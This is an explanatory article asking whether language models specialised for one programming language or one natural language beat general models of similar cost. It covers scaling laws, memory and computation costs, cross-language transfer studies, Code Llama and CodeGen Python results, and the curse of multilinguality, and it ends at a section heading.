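# Specialised versus general language models for single languages and programming domains

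## What is a specialised language model, and what counts as similar cost?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. People use them to write prose, answer questions and produce computer code. Most models that programmers use are general, meaning that one model works in dozens of programming languages and several human ones, and can also discuss subjects such as medicine or medieval history. A specialised model serves one natural language, one programming language or one field. Its makers train it for that purpose, adapt an existing model, or cut down a larger one.

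Programmers who work mainly in one language often wonder why they have to run a general model. One of them asked this on Hacker News in late 2025, worried that commercial coding tools might become unaffordable. The programmer wanted models that could run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, one that knew only Python and another to load for work in Zig, and reasoned that a model could be very small if it didn't need to know about US presidential elections. Bhattacharjee's *Why not Language Specific SLMs as coding agents* makes a similar proposal. It argues that a Python model doesn't need Java's conventions or C++'s memory management, and that without them it could get by with 500 million parameters, a small fraction of what current models have. *MonoCoder* (2023), which presents a model for supercomputer programs, also calls it "confusing" that other researchers started from models trained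 on many unrelated natural and programming languages.

Both people who replied on Hacker News raised the same difficulty. Programmers give instructions in English, so the model has to understand English, and that requires training on enormous amounts of English text about all kinds of subjects.

### Basic terms

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps so that the token that actually comes next in the training text gets a higher probability.

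Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over many tokens, and lower is better. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a guess among seven equally likely tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that these numbers depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Two losses can therefore be compared fairly only on the same text with the same tokens.

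The first and by far the longest stage of training is pretraining, which uses a huge body of text. Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024), a general model with 70 billion parameters that officially supports eight natural languages, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Continued pretraining trains the model further in the same way, but on text from one language or field. Finetuning is shorter and uses a small, chosen dataset, often of questions with good answers.

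### How narrow, and by what method

The word "specialised" covers two separate properties of a model. The first is how narrow its purpose is. A medical model serves a whole field, and a code model serves all programming, which is broad for someone who writes only Python. A Python model is narrower. A model for a single natural language, such as Finnish, is limited to that language but may cover every subject.

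The other property is the method used to make the model. A developer can pretrain a model from scratch on the chosen text alone, or take a general model and continue pretraining it or finetune it. IBM's *What code LLMs mean for the future of software development* describes code models made both ways. A developer can also delete parts of a general model, which is called pruning. Quanta Magazine traces pruning to a 1989 paper in which Yann LeCun argued that up to 90% of a trained network's parameters could be removed without harm. His argument concerned parameters that do little for any task, but someone who wants a Python model hopes to delete parameters that are useful for other tasks, which are harder to find.

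A model's purpose and its training method vary independently, and much of the confusion in forum threads comes from treating them as the same thing. Meta's Code Llama Python, for example, has the narrow purpose the Hacker News programmer wanted. But Meta built the Code Llama family on Llama 2, a general model, as Willison reported when Code Llama was released in 2023, in *Introducing Code Llama, a state-of-the-art large language model for coding*. The model had therefore trained on a great deal of ordinary English before its Python training began. If it writes good Python, that is evidence for continued pretraining on one language, but not evidence that a model can do without the English.

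### Three costs

The claim that a narrow model would be "more efficient" needs a cost to be efficient in, and there are three in common use.

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual estimate, from Kaplan and colleagues, is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

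Memory use depends on the total number of parameters, since the machine has to hold all of them. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a billion parameters take two gigabytes. Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, reduces the memory needed but may lower quality.

The computation needed to generate each token determines a model's speed and electricity bill in use. It is about two operations per active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. In many models every parameter is active. A mixture-of-experts model has layers containing many alternative subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token, so most of its parameters are inactive at any moment. The training formula for such a model also counts only the active parameters.

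Different measures of cost can rank models in opposite orders, as two general models from Alibaba's Qwen family show. The parameter counts and file sizes below come from Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*; the operation counts follow from the rules above.

| | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 397 billion | 27 billion |
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 27 billion |
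| Size at full precision | 807 GB | 55.6 GB |
| Operations per generated token | about 34 billion | about 54 billion |
| Operations per training token | about 102 billion | about 162 billion |

Qwen's developers report that their 27-billion-parameter model beats their 397-billion-parameter one on all the major coding benchmarks. The smaller model needs less than a fourteenth as much memory, but it does about 60% more arithmetic for every token it generates. Training it would also have taken about 60% more computation if both models had used the same amount of training text. A claim that a specialised model beats a general one "of similar cost" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which cost is meant, such as memory or computation.

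Memory is the resource that matters most to the programmer with the laptop. Willison ran a version of Qwen3.6-27B with its parameters compressed to about four bits each, and it took up 16.8 gigabytes, more than the 16 gigabytes on the programmer's laptop.

### The scaling law

How much does a model lose by being smaller, or by reading less? The standard answer is a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, often known as the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with its help:

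L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, which the researchers found by training more than 400 models and fitting a curve to the results. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model with unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable; *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes it as inherent in language. A/N^a is the extra loss from too few parameters, and B/D^b the extra loss from too little training data. The first shrinks as the model grows and the second as the training data grows, but both shrink more and more slowly.

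*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted values as A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters reduces the size term by about 21%, and doubling the text reduces the data term by about 18%. For a fixed amount of training computation, loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested the fit in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They found that the parameter counts behind it were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but when they refitted the law under three readings of those counts, they got nearly the same constants and the same ratio of 20 each time.

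That ratio minimises loss for a given amount of training computation but ignores the resources needed to run the model. A model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens uses the same training computation as one of 7 billion trained on 14 trillion. The size and data terms add up to about 0.25 for the large model and 0.27 for the small one, so the small model's loss is roughly 0.02 higher, but it needs a tenth of the memory. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the calculation goes well beyond the 500 billion tokens on which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law. This trade-off is why developers now train small models on far more text than the ratio recommends. Llama 3.3 was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter. If there is enough text, this approach can also produce a small model that needs fewer resources to run, without specialising it at all.

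### Freed capacity or lost data

The law makes it possible to state the forum argument more exactly.

Advocates of narrow models expect specialisation to free capacity. Python is only part of what a general model has to learn, so a Python model should need fewer parameters to reach a given loss on Python. In the formula, A would be smaller, and perhaps E as well. *Scaling Laws for Code: A More Data-Hungry Regime* (2025) offers some support for this. It found that code has a lower irreducible loss than natural language, which fits code's strict syntax and many stock phrases.

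The same paper, however, found that extra parameters helped more with code than with natural language, which is a reason to doubt very small models. Its researchers had expected code models to stop improving early as they grew. Bhattacharjee's 500-million-parameter Python model would have one fifty-fourth of the parameters of Qwen3.6-27B, and under the constants above its size term would be almost four times as large. Python would have to be much easier to learn alone than alongside other material to make up the difference. Those constants come from general text, and a law for Python alone would have its own constants. A different paper, *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (2025), fitted a separate law for each of seven programming languages, using 420 training runs.

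The opposite expectation is that narrowing discards useful data. Suppose a developer has 1.4 trillion tokens of mixed text for a 70-billion-parameter model and keeps only the tenth that is in the target language. The data term rises from about 0.16 to about 0.31. That increase is larger than the model's entire size term, about 0.08, so on these figures no amount of freed capacity could offset it.

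But the calculation counts a discarded token as equal in value to one that was kept, and this is the main point of disagreement. If a page of Java teaches a model nothing about Python, leaving it out of a Python model's training does no harm, and the capacity argument holds. If it teaches loops, sorting and error handling that carry over, it may be worth a good fraction of a page of Python. Researchers speak of transfer when training on one language or field improves another, and of interference when it makes the other worse. *Why domain specific LLMs won’t exist*, a post on the blog Simian Words, argues that transfer is so strong that abilities from different fields multiply one another, and concludes that narrow models will always lose. The post offers this as an intuition, based largely on the absence of successful specialised models. An early measurement gives mild support for transfer.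 Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and found that as loss on web pages fell, loss on books and Wikipedia fell with it, and the gap stayed roughly constant. But all of that text was ordinary prose, which varies much less between sources than Java differs from Python.

The amount of text available in the target language also matters. A developer who drops Java can use the saved computation to train on more Python until the new Python runs out. After that, the model has to train on the same files again, which helps less with each repetition. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives a version of the scaling law that accounts for this diminishing value. With unlimited Python, there would be good reason to expect a Python-only model to reach a lower loss. The scarcer the target language, the more the model depends on training data from related languages.

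*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) acknowledges that loss is an imperfect guide to how well a model does a job, so even a clear result on loss would not fully settle which model works better. A Python model might predict Python files very accurately and still misread a request to fix a payroll calculation.

### Narrow models already exist

Specialised models already exist, although users who ask about them tend to assume otherwise. Salesforce released the CodeGen family in 2022 with Python-only versions, the smallest of which has 350 million parameters. Code Llama Python followed in 2023. Rare languages have specialised models too. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* adapts models to Pharo, whose editor could previously suggest only one token at a time, and reports that they complete code better than general models.

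The premise that users need only one language also needs some qualification. Bhattacharjee writes that most developers spend most of their careers in one or two languages, but concedes that a Python project usually contains database queries, shell scripts and configuration files. In a developer survey by Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31,771 people marked the languages they wanted to work in over the next year. The shares for the ten most popular languages add up to 290%, so respondents chose about three of those ten on average. These answers show what people want to use rather than what they do use, but they suggest that developers as a group need more than Python.

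Narrow models have been available for years, so it is puzzling that they did not become the usual choice, even among people who run models on their own machines and have the most to gain from a small one. The investor Tomasz Tunguz counted the models named in a 2026 Hacker News thread of more than 500 comments about replacing commercial models with local ones for daily coding. Two general Qwen models came first, with 33% and 20% of mentions. In a comment that Willison (2026) reprinted in June, Georgi Gerganov, who maintains widely used software for running models locally, wrote that he had been using the second of them, Qwen3.6-27B, almost daily for small coding tasks.

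## Does training on one programming language beat training on several?

Researchers can measure how much Java code helps a Python model by training the same model with and without the Java. The largest such study, *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters*, reports more than a thousand training runs. For six of the seven languages it tested, models did better when they also learned a second language. The exception was Python, the language that both Bhattacharjee and the Hacker News programmer had in mind, where adding a second language usually made results slightly worse.

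### How languages differ when trained alone

The researchers first trained models on Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go or Rust alone. For each language, they combined ten model sizes, from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, with six amounts of text, from 2 to 64 billion tokens. They fitted the seven separate scaling laws to these 420 runs.

Python had the largest exponents, so its loss falls fastest as the model or the amount of training text grows. Rust's were notably smaller, and Rust models level off sooner. The irreducible loss was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust (about equal), Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. The researchers attribute this order to C#'s strict type system and uniform conventions, whereas Python lets programmers write the same thing in many ways.

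That is plausible, but differences in how wordy the languages are could produce much the same ranking. Loss is an average per token, and a language with a lot of boilerplate has many tokens that are easy to guess. A low loss on C# therefore doesn't mean that a whole C# program is easier to write than the equivalent Python one.

### A second language against a second pass

The mixing experiment trained 28 models, one for each of seven single-language baselines and 21 language pairs, with a budget of 128 billion tokens per model. Each baseline model trained on 64 billion tokens of the target language twice. Each paired model trained on those tokens once, along with 64 billion tokens of another language. The researchers then measured loss on unseen text in the target language.

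The published table lists its losses in a different column order from its percentages, and the formula for the gain subtracts the wrong way round, so an improvement comes out negative. Once the losses are in the correct columns, they match the percentages almost everywhere. The figures below use the corrected order, and a minus sign means a lower loss, which is better.

| Target language | Loss after two passes | Most helpful partner | Least helpful partner |
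|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.753 | Java (−1.4%) | Rust (+2.7%) |
| Java | 0.903 | C# (−20.6%) | Python (−6.0%) |
| JavaScript | 0.542 | Python (−5.5%) | Go (−1.3%) |
| TypeScript | 0.535 | Python (−4.2%) | Rust (−1.2%) |
| C# | 0.346 | Python (−3.8%) | Go (−1.9%) |
| Go | 0.433 | Python (−4.8%) | JavaScript (−2.7%) |
| Rust | 0.395 | JavaScript (−4.2%) | Go (−2.8%) |

Six languages gained from every partner. Python gained only from Java, and its loss rose by 1% to 3% with each of the others.

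Java's 20% gain from C# is the largest but also the least trustworthy. The other six baselines rank in the same order as the single-language fits, from C# at the bottom to Python at the top. Java's baseline should be near Rust's, at around 0.4, but it is the highest of all, and even the best mixture only lowers it to 0.718. Something about the Java text or the Java test files was probably unusual. Without Java, the gains range from 1.2% to 5.5%. With only one model per combination, the smallest gains and some of Python's losses could be due to chance.

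The experiment also can't show whether a developer with 128 billion different tokens of Rust should replace half of them with JavaScript, because no model in it was trained on that many different tokens of one language. Its comparison with a second pass over the same text is relevant to developers who have run out of new text in the target language.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, cite earlier work showing that up to about four passes over a text are nearly as valuable as new text. If that holds for code, the second pass was a strong baseline. The other paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Code: A More Data-Hungry Regime*, allows a rough estimate of the difference. Under its law for code in general, the loss of a model with 3.1 billion parameters falls by about 3% when its fresh text doubles from 64 to 128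 billion tokens. Fresh text should therefore beat a second pass by no more than about 3%, and several languages gained more than that from a partner language. The estimate isn't conclusive, because its constants come from different code and test files, but mixing may well match fresh text for a language such as Go. For Python, mixing is probably worse than fresh text, since most mixtures did worse even than repetition.

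Running out of training text is also more common than it sounds, because code models need so much of it. *A More Data-Hungry Regime* compared three models trained with the same amount of computation. The one with 2.27 billion parameters, trained on 341 billion tokens (about 150 per parameter), reached a lower loss than either a larger model trained on less text or a smaller one trained on more. The usual ratio for prose is 20 tokens per parameter. At 150, a Python model with 7 billion parameters would need over a trillion tokens of Python, while the cleaned public collection used in the paper held about 1.2 trillion tokens across all its programming languages.

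Mixing also helps when the target text is very scarce. In more than 2,000 runs, Sedova and colleagues found that models could usefully train on a small body of target text 15 to 20 times if it was mixed with plenty of other text, which kept the models from memorising it. Their models had at most 0.8 billion parameters and trained on natural languages, mathematics and scientific papers, so the exact numbers may not carry over to OCaml.

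### Why one language helps another

A model that has learned binary search from Java needs to learn only Go's syntax to write it in Go. *Every Programming Language Matters* stresses the importance of similar syntax and advises developers to train models on related languages together.

Its own figures only partly support that advice. TypeScript is JavaScript with type declarations added, yet JavaScript gained more from Python (5.5%) than from TypeScript (4.7%). C# was the best partner for Java, but Java was nearly the worst partner for C#, lowering its loss by just 1.9%. Similarity can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

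Python shows the same asymmetry. Pairing Python with another language lowered the other language's loss by an average of 4.7% but raised Python's by an average of 1.2%. A likely but untested reason is that Python text is the least predictable of the seven languages, so a model learns the most from each token of it. The stricter languages may mostly repeat what a model already learns from Python. Python's large exponent for data also matters, because a model that still improves with more Python loses more when another language replaces some of it.

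Translated code may also have contributed to the measured gains. The researchers describe their training text as parallel, with the same programs in Python and in other languages. This makes it easy for a model to match one notation with another, but the second language adds few new algorithms, so the net effect on the gains is hard to guess.

Ordinary code collections rarely contain the same program in several languages. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parallel-SFT* that web text in different natural languages often covers the same events and sometimes includes translations on the same page. A code file, however, is almost always in one language, and a Python script for training a language model rarely has a Ruby counterpart, because people use Ruby for other things.

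Transfer between languages largely failed in one experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes programs and training reinforces the ones that pass tests. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, on programming-contest problems in one language at a time. Training in Go, PHP or Ruby improved the model's performance in that language, but training in one of ten other languages improved performance in these three little and sometimes reduced it. Results were better when the researchers first finetuned the model on the same problems solved in eight languages. Training in Python then sometimes improved performance in another language more than training in that language directly. It seems that a model can make only limited use of knowledge shared between languages until it has learned to connect them.

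*Every Programming Language Matters* tried a similar idea in pretraining, placing each program next to its translation. Every pair included Python, but the models also became better at translating between languages they had never seen paired, such as Java and Go. The results for writing new code were mixed. At 7 billion parameters, the average score over five languages rose from 32.5% to 33.8%, but Java accounted for all of the rise, going from 14.6% to 32.3%, while Python fell from 34.2% to 26.2%.

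### Dividing a budget among languages

The same researchers turned their measurements into a recipe for dividing training text among the seven languages. They extended the scaling law so that its exponents and irreducible loss are averages of the single-language values, weighted by each language's share p of the text. In place of the amount of text D, the law uses an effective amount:

D_x = D × (1 + γ × Σ p_i p_j τ_ij)

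Here τ_ij is the transfer between languages i and j, taken from the mixing experiment, and γ sets how much transfer counts overall. With only one language, there are no pairs to add up, so D_x equals D. The bonus is largest when two languages that help each other both have substantial shares.

To test the recipe, the researchers trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 350 billion tokens of code and 50 billion of educational web pages. The first model's code was split evenly, with 50 billion tokens for each of seven programming languages. The second model's had more Python, less Rust and Go, and balanced amounts of related pairs such as JavaScript and TypeScript. The second model scored higher on average at both writing and translating code, and its scores didn't drop much in any language. The recipe is useful for building a general coding model, but because it aims for the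 best average over seven languages, it doesn't show how much data from the other six to keep for a developer who cares only about Python.

The paper goes further and claims that mixed training is superior to finetuning on a single language. Its mixing experiment doesn't test that claim because every model was trained from scratch, and results from two older families of Python models suggest the opposite.

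### The Python specialists of 2022 and 2023

Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeGen*, trained their models first on mostly English text, then on six programming languages to produce CodeGen-Multi. They then continued training that model on Python alone to produce CodeGen-Mono. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) followed the same pattern for Meta's *Code Llama*. They started with Llama 2, which had already been trained on two trillion tokens, and trained it on a further 500 billion, mainly code (a trillion for the largest version). They then trained the Python versions on another 100 billion tokens, three quarters of them Python.

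Both teams used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The scores are the percentage solved at the first attempt.

| Model | Several languages | Python version | Extra tokens for the Python version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2.7B | 14.5 | 23.7 | about 150 billion |
| CodeGen 16.1B | 18.3 | 29.3 | about 300 billion |
| Code Llama 7B | 33.5 | 38.4 | 100 billion |
| Code Llama 13B | 36.0 | 43.3 | 100 billion |
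| Code Llama 34B | 48.8 | 53.7 | 100 billion |
| Code Llama 70B | 53.0 | 57.3 | 100 billion |

The Python version did better every time, but it had also trained for longer. CodeGen-Mono trained on Python for as many steps as CodeGen-Multi had trained on six languages. For the largest model, this came to about four passes over 72 billion tokens, by which point it had seen roughly seven times as much Python as CodeGen-Multi. Nijkamp and colleagues attribute the improvement to the amount of Python. Neither team trained a general model on the same number of extra tokens in mixed languages as a control. Such a model would probably have improved as well, since Code Llama was still getting better at the end of its 500 billion training tokens.

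Still, Code Llama's results favour specialisation when a smaller Python model is compared with a larger general one. The 7-billion-parameter Python model beat the 13-billion-parameter general model on HumanEval and, narrowly, on MBPP, a second set of Python exercises. It needs about half the memory and, counting every stage from the start of Llama 2's training, took only a little over half the training computation. For someone writing Python on a small machine in 2023, the specialised model was the better choice.

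The extra Python training did little harm to performance in other languages. Across six of them, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 26.3% to 27.5%, and that of the 34-billion-parameter model fell from 36.4% to 35.1%. The Python version of StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter code model from the same period, gained about three points on HumanEval and hardly changed in other languages. These models had learned many languages before they specialised, and a short final stage of training didn't erase that knowledge. Each Python version also needs as much memory as the general one, because it has the same number of parameters.

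### How uneven are newer models?

More recent models show the effect that a heavier emphasis on Python can have. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 open models on contest problems from early 2025, with each problem to be solved in twelve languages. The models did best in Python, solving 48% of the problems on average, followed by Java and C++ at about 44% each. Scala was last at under 29%. Four of the models illustrate the range, with scores again given as the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

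| Model | Python | Rust | Average of twelve languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 2.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 40.1 | 48.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.6 | 61.9 | 59.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1 | 70.5 | 67.8 |

Ivanova and colleagues single out OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B as one of two models not explicitly trained on multiple programming languages. It beats Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, by almost seven points in Python but is nearly useless in Rust. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller general model, practically equals Nemotron in Python and does almost as well in Rust as in Python. The developers used different data and methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it does show that a general model can be good in both languages without needing more memory than a model that is good only in Python.

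Some of the failures may have little to do with programming ability. The test requires programs to read input and print output in a fixed format, and a program with a correct algorithm scores nothing if it gets the format wrong.

### Languages with little public code

The contrast is starker for rare languages. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated 227 hard problems into nine languages and gave them to four models. The models solved 59% to 89% of the problems in Python and Java, and 27% to 84% in Lua, R, Julia, Haskell and Racket. They solved only 0% to 1% in Gleam and MoonBit, which reached a stable or public release only in 2024. GitHub had 21.5 million Python repositories at the time, compared with 22,200 for Racket and 400 for MoonBit.

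A language can be widely used and still lack training text. *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* (2023) gives the example of COBOL, which runs many financial systems. There may be over 775 billion lines of COBOL, but nearly all are private. Most R code is public but has licences that discourage its use for training.

Specialisation clearly helps here. Giagnorio and colleagues tried adding examples or documentation to the prompt, finetuning, and continued pretraining on the few thousand repositories they could find. Continued pretraining worked best and brought scores to about 15%, but a model already trained to follow instructions can lose that ability in the process. They therefore applied it to the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They then subtracted the base model's original parameters from those of the instruction-following version and added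 the difference to their newly trained model. This raised scores above 25% without having to train the model to follow instructions again.

That is a large gain for a narrow model, but it depended on the general model's earlier training. A few hundred MoonBit repositories would hardly be enough to train a new model to program.

Another approach is to generate the missing training data. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (Cassano, 2023) used a code model to write tests for existing Python functions and then translate the functions into Julia, Lua, OCaml, R or Racket. Keeping only the translations that passed the tests produced tens of thousands of examples. Code Llama and StarCoder models finetuned on these examples, including a specialised OCaml model, outperformed other finetuned versions of the same models.

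### Does a coding model need ordinary prose?

If other programming languages are worth keeping in the training data, the next candidate for removal is prose. *A More Data-Hungry Regime* tested this with 117 runs on pure code and 234 on mixtures containing 30% or 70% prose. It compared models that had read the same amount of code, which favoured the mixtures because those models also read the prose and used extra computation to process it.

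Even so, pure code did better at larger scales. For a model with 0.94 billion parameters, the fitted curves predicted a lower loss with pure code at every amount of code. They predicted that prose would help very small models, especially when code was scarce. At 31.6 million parameters, adding 30% prose was predicted to lower the loss until the model had read nearly 300 tokens of code per parameter. That finding is an extrapolation well below the smallest model trained, which had about 200 million parameters.

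The Code Llama results seem to point the other way. Rozière and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on the same code-heavy mixture, instead of starting from Llama 2. By the end of training, it had only reached the loss that Code Llama achieved with 240 billion fewer tokens. Starting from a general model therefore saved about half the code training, but Llama 2 had already been trained on two trillion tokens, 80 billion of them code. A developer who can download Llama 2 benefits from that saving, while one who has to train both stages uses far more tokens overall.

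These results concern loss on code, not how well a model understands requests. Code files contain some English, and Nijkamp and colleagues suggest that models learn to turn descriptions into programs from comments that describe the code below them. That may be enough for completing a half-written function, but it may not be enough for following longer instructions. Meta kept some ordinary prose in Code Llama's training because early experiments suggested that it improved scores on MBPP, where the tasks are worded in English. On APPS, a benchmark with longer and less direct problem descriptions, the 34-billion-parameter Python version solved 28.9% of the introductory problems within five attempts, against 32.8% for the general version. Rozière and colleagues thought that understanding such problems was often harder for a model than writing the solution.

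## Does training on one natural language beat training on many?

A model that learns many natural languages must fit them all into the same parameters, so at a fixed model size, each added language can make it worse at the others. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. A model that learns only Swedish should therefore reach a given loss with fewer parameters than one that also learns ninety-nine other languages. But it needs much more Swedish text, and the web may not contain enough. Bielik, a Polish model, beats general models of its size on several Polish tests. Its makers built it by training a general model further, mostly on Polish and English.

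### Where the curse comes from

Conneau and colleagues, who named the curse of multilinguality in 2020, described an early phase in which adding languages helps, above all for languages with little text, and a later phase in which it hurts. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model can share many of its parameters between languages, but each language also needs some of its own, and with enough languages the model runs out. Small models have the fewest parameters, so extra languages hurt their performance most.

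If that is right, more text shouldn't fix the problem, but a bigger model should. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) supports both predictions. Its models read text as images, so they have no token vocabulary to divide among languages. The researchers gave each language the same amount of text and computation, regardless of how many others the model learned. As they added languages, performance on the four languages common to all the multilingual models fell on all five benchmarks. A larger model trained on the full set of languages beat the smaller models, including one trained only on English, on every benchmark.

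*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) found a much stronger effect on a narrow task, turning informal spellings into standard ones. Performance peaked at two or three languages and had fallen about 40% by twelve, even though the total amount of training text grew with each added language. With the total capped, it fell about 52%.

The curse of multilinguality is therefore an argument for specialised models only where model size is limited. A developer with more memory available can build a larger general model instead.

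### How much does a second language help?

The largest set of measurements comes from *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), which reports 774 training experiments on web text in more than 400 languages. The models had 10 million to 8 billion parameters and were tested in 48 languages.

To measure how much one language helps another, they trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of a target language such as French. They trained another model of the same size on an even mixture of French and, say, Spanish, and noted how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss on French. From these two numbers they calculated a bilingual transfer score:

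score = −(T − 2d) / d

Here d is the 42 billion tokens of the French-only model and T is the total for the bilingual one. Half of the bilingual model's text is French, so if Spanish makes no difference, the model needs 84 billion tokens to see 42 billion French ones, and the score is 0. A model that needs 63 billion scores +0.5, and one that needs 105 billion scores −0.5. A score of +1 would mean that a Spanish token helps as much as a French one.

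A developer who has plenty of French text and cares only about French should therefore mix in Spanish only if the score is above +1. The average scores were far lower, at −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Taken at face value, −0.23 means that the bilingual model needed about 94 billion tokens instead of 84 billion, so adding the second language slightly hindered learning of the first. These results look less favourable to mixing than those for programming languages, but the single-language models in the programming comparison trained on the same text twice, while the ones here trained on new text throughout.

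The researchers measured about 80 pairs directly and predicted the others from shorter experiments, so scores for individual pairs are less certain than the averages. Scores were higher for pairs that shared a script or a language family, and script mattered more. Longpre and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the benefit comes from shared words and word parts. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, followed by French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner.

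Training on one language often helps with another but not the reverse, as with Java and C#. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian. Across all pairs, however, the benefit in one direction gives almost no indication of the benefit in the other.

Training on one language can help a model with another, even when the two have different scripts and few tokens in common. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because much of what a model learns from English text, for example, is not specific to English. The study compared models that had each learned a single language, with no text or parameters in common. When the models processed translations of the same sentences, their internal representations had an average similarity of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 when the sentences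 were shuffled so that they no longer matched. The researchers could also take the English model's internal state during a factual question, rotate it mathematically and insert it into the German model, which then usually gave the English model's answer.

### The cost of a shared vocabulary

A tokeniser divides text into tokens from a fixed list, which had 64,000 entries in the *ATLAS* experiments. When one list serves hundreds of languages, each language gets fewer entries, so the tokeniser breaks more words into pieces.

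Longpre and colleagues isolated the effect of a shared vocabulary by training single-language models with two vocabularies, one made for that language and one made for all the languages. With the multilingual vocabulary, a model needed more computation to reach the same loss. Training on the multilingual mixture also made models less efficient. English lost the most efficiency because training on English helps other languages more than training on them helps English, and the same is true of Python among programming languages.

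Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, found signs of the same problem in how models handle ambiguous words. They tested single-language and multilingual models from the same families against people's judgements of how closely two uses of an English or Spanish word were related. The multilingual models did consistently worse. They split more words into several tokens, their attention mechanisms gave less weight to the context that settles a word's meaning, and their internal representations were less varied. Statistically, these three weaknesses accounted for the whole gap.

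### A law for adding languages

To predict what happens with more than two languages, Longpre and colleagues extended the Chinchilla law:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens in the language being tested. L∞ is the irreducible loss. When K is 1, the formula is the ordinary Chinchilla law. The researchers fitted the formula to models trained on text divided evenly among up to 50 languages.

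The fitted value of φ is 0.11, which is positive, so the loss from having too few parameters grows as languages are added. This is the curse of multilinguality. Going from one language to four raises this loss by about 16%. The fitted value of ψ is −0.04, which is negative, so the loss from having too little text shrinks, by about 5% for four languages, because text in the other languages partly makes up for what is missing. These percentages assume that the amount of text per language stays the same. If the total stays the same instead, each of the four languages gets a quarter as much text, and the loss from having too little text rises too.

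Suppose a developer wants to multiply the number of languages by r without making the model worse at any of them. The most efficient way is to keep both the size term and the data term constant. The size term stays constant if the number of parameters is multiplied by r^(φ/α), and the data term stays constant if the text per language is multiplied by r^(ψ/β), which is less than 1. The published example is for four times as many languages. Applying the same exponents to a hundred languages is an extrapolation, because the law is based on mixtures of at most 50.

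| Compared with a single-language model of equal loss | 4 languages | 100 languages (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.4 times | about 3 times |
| Text in each language | 0.69 times | about 0.28 times |
| Total text | 2.74 times | about 28 times |
| Training computation | about 3.8 times | about 87 times |
| Training computation for separate models | 4 times | 100 times |

For a provider that wants all hundred languages, the general model saves only about 13% of the training computation, but it replaces a hundred specialised models with one that is three times the size of each.

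Someone who needs only Swedish would prefer the single-language model, which takes a third of the memory and a third of the computation per token. This saving is worthwhile but far smaller than the forum argument for narrow models suggests, because dropping 99 of 100 languages removes only two thirds of the parameters. The Swedish model also needs about three and a half times as much Swedish text as the general model.

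*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep its quality. The paper also found that real models lose quality, so training does not achieve what the proof shows is possible.

### A study that found almost no curse

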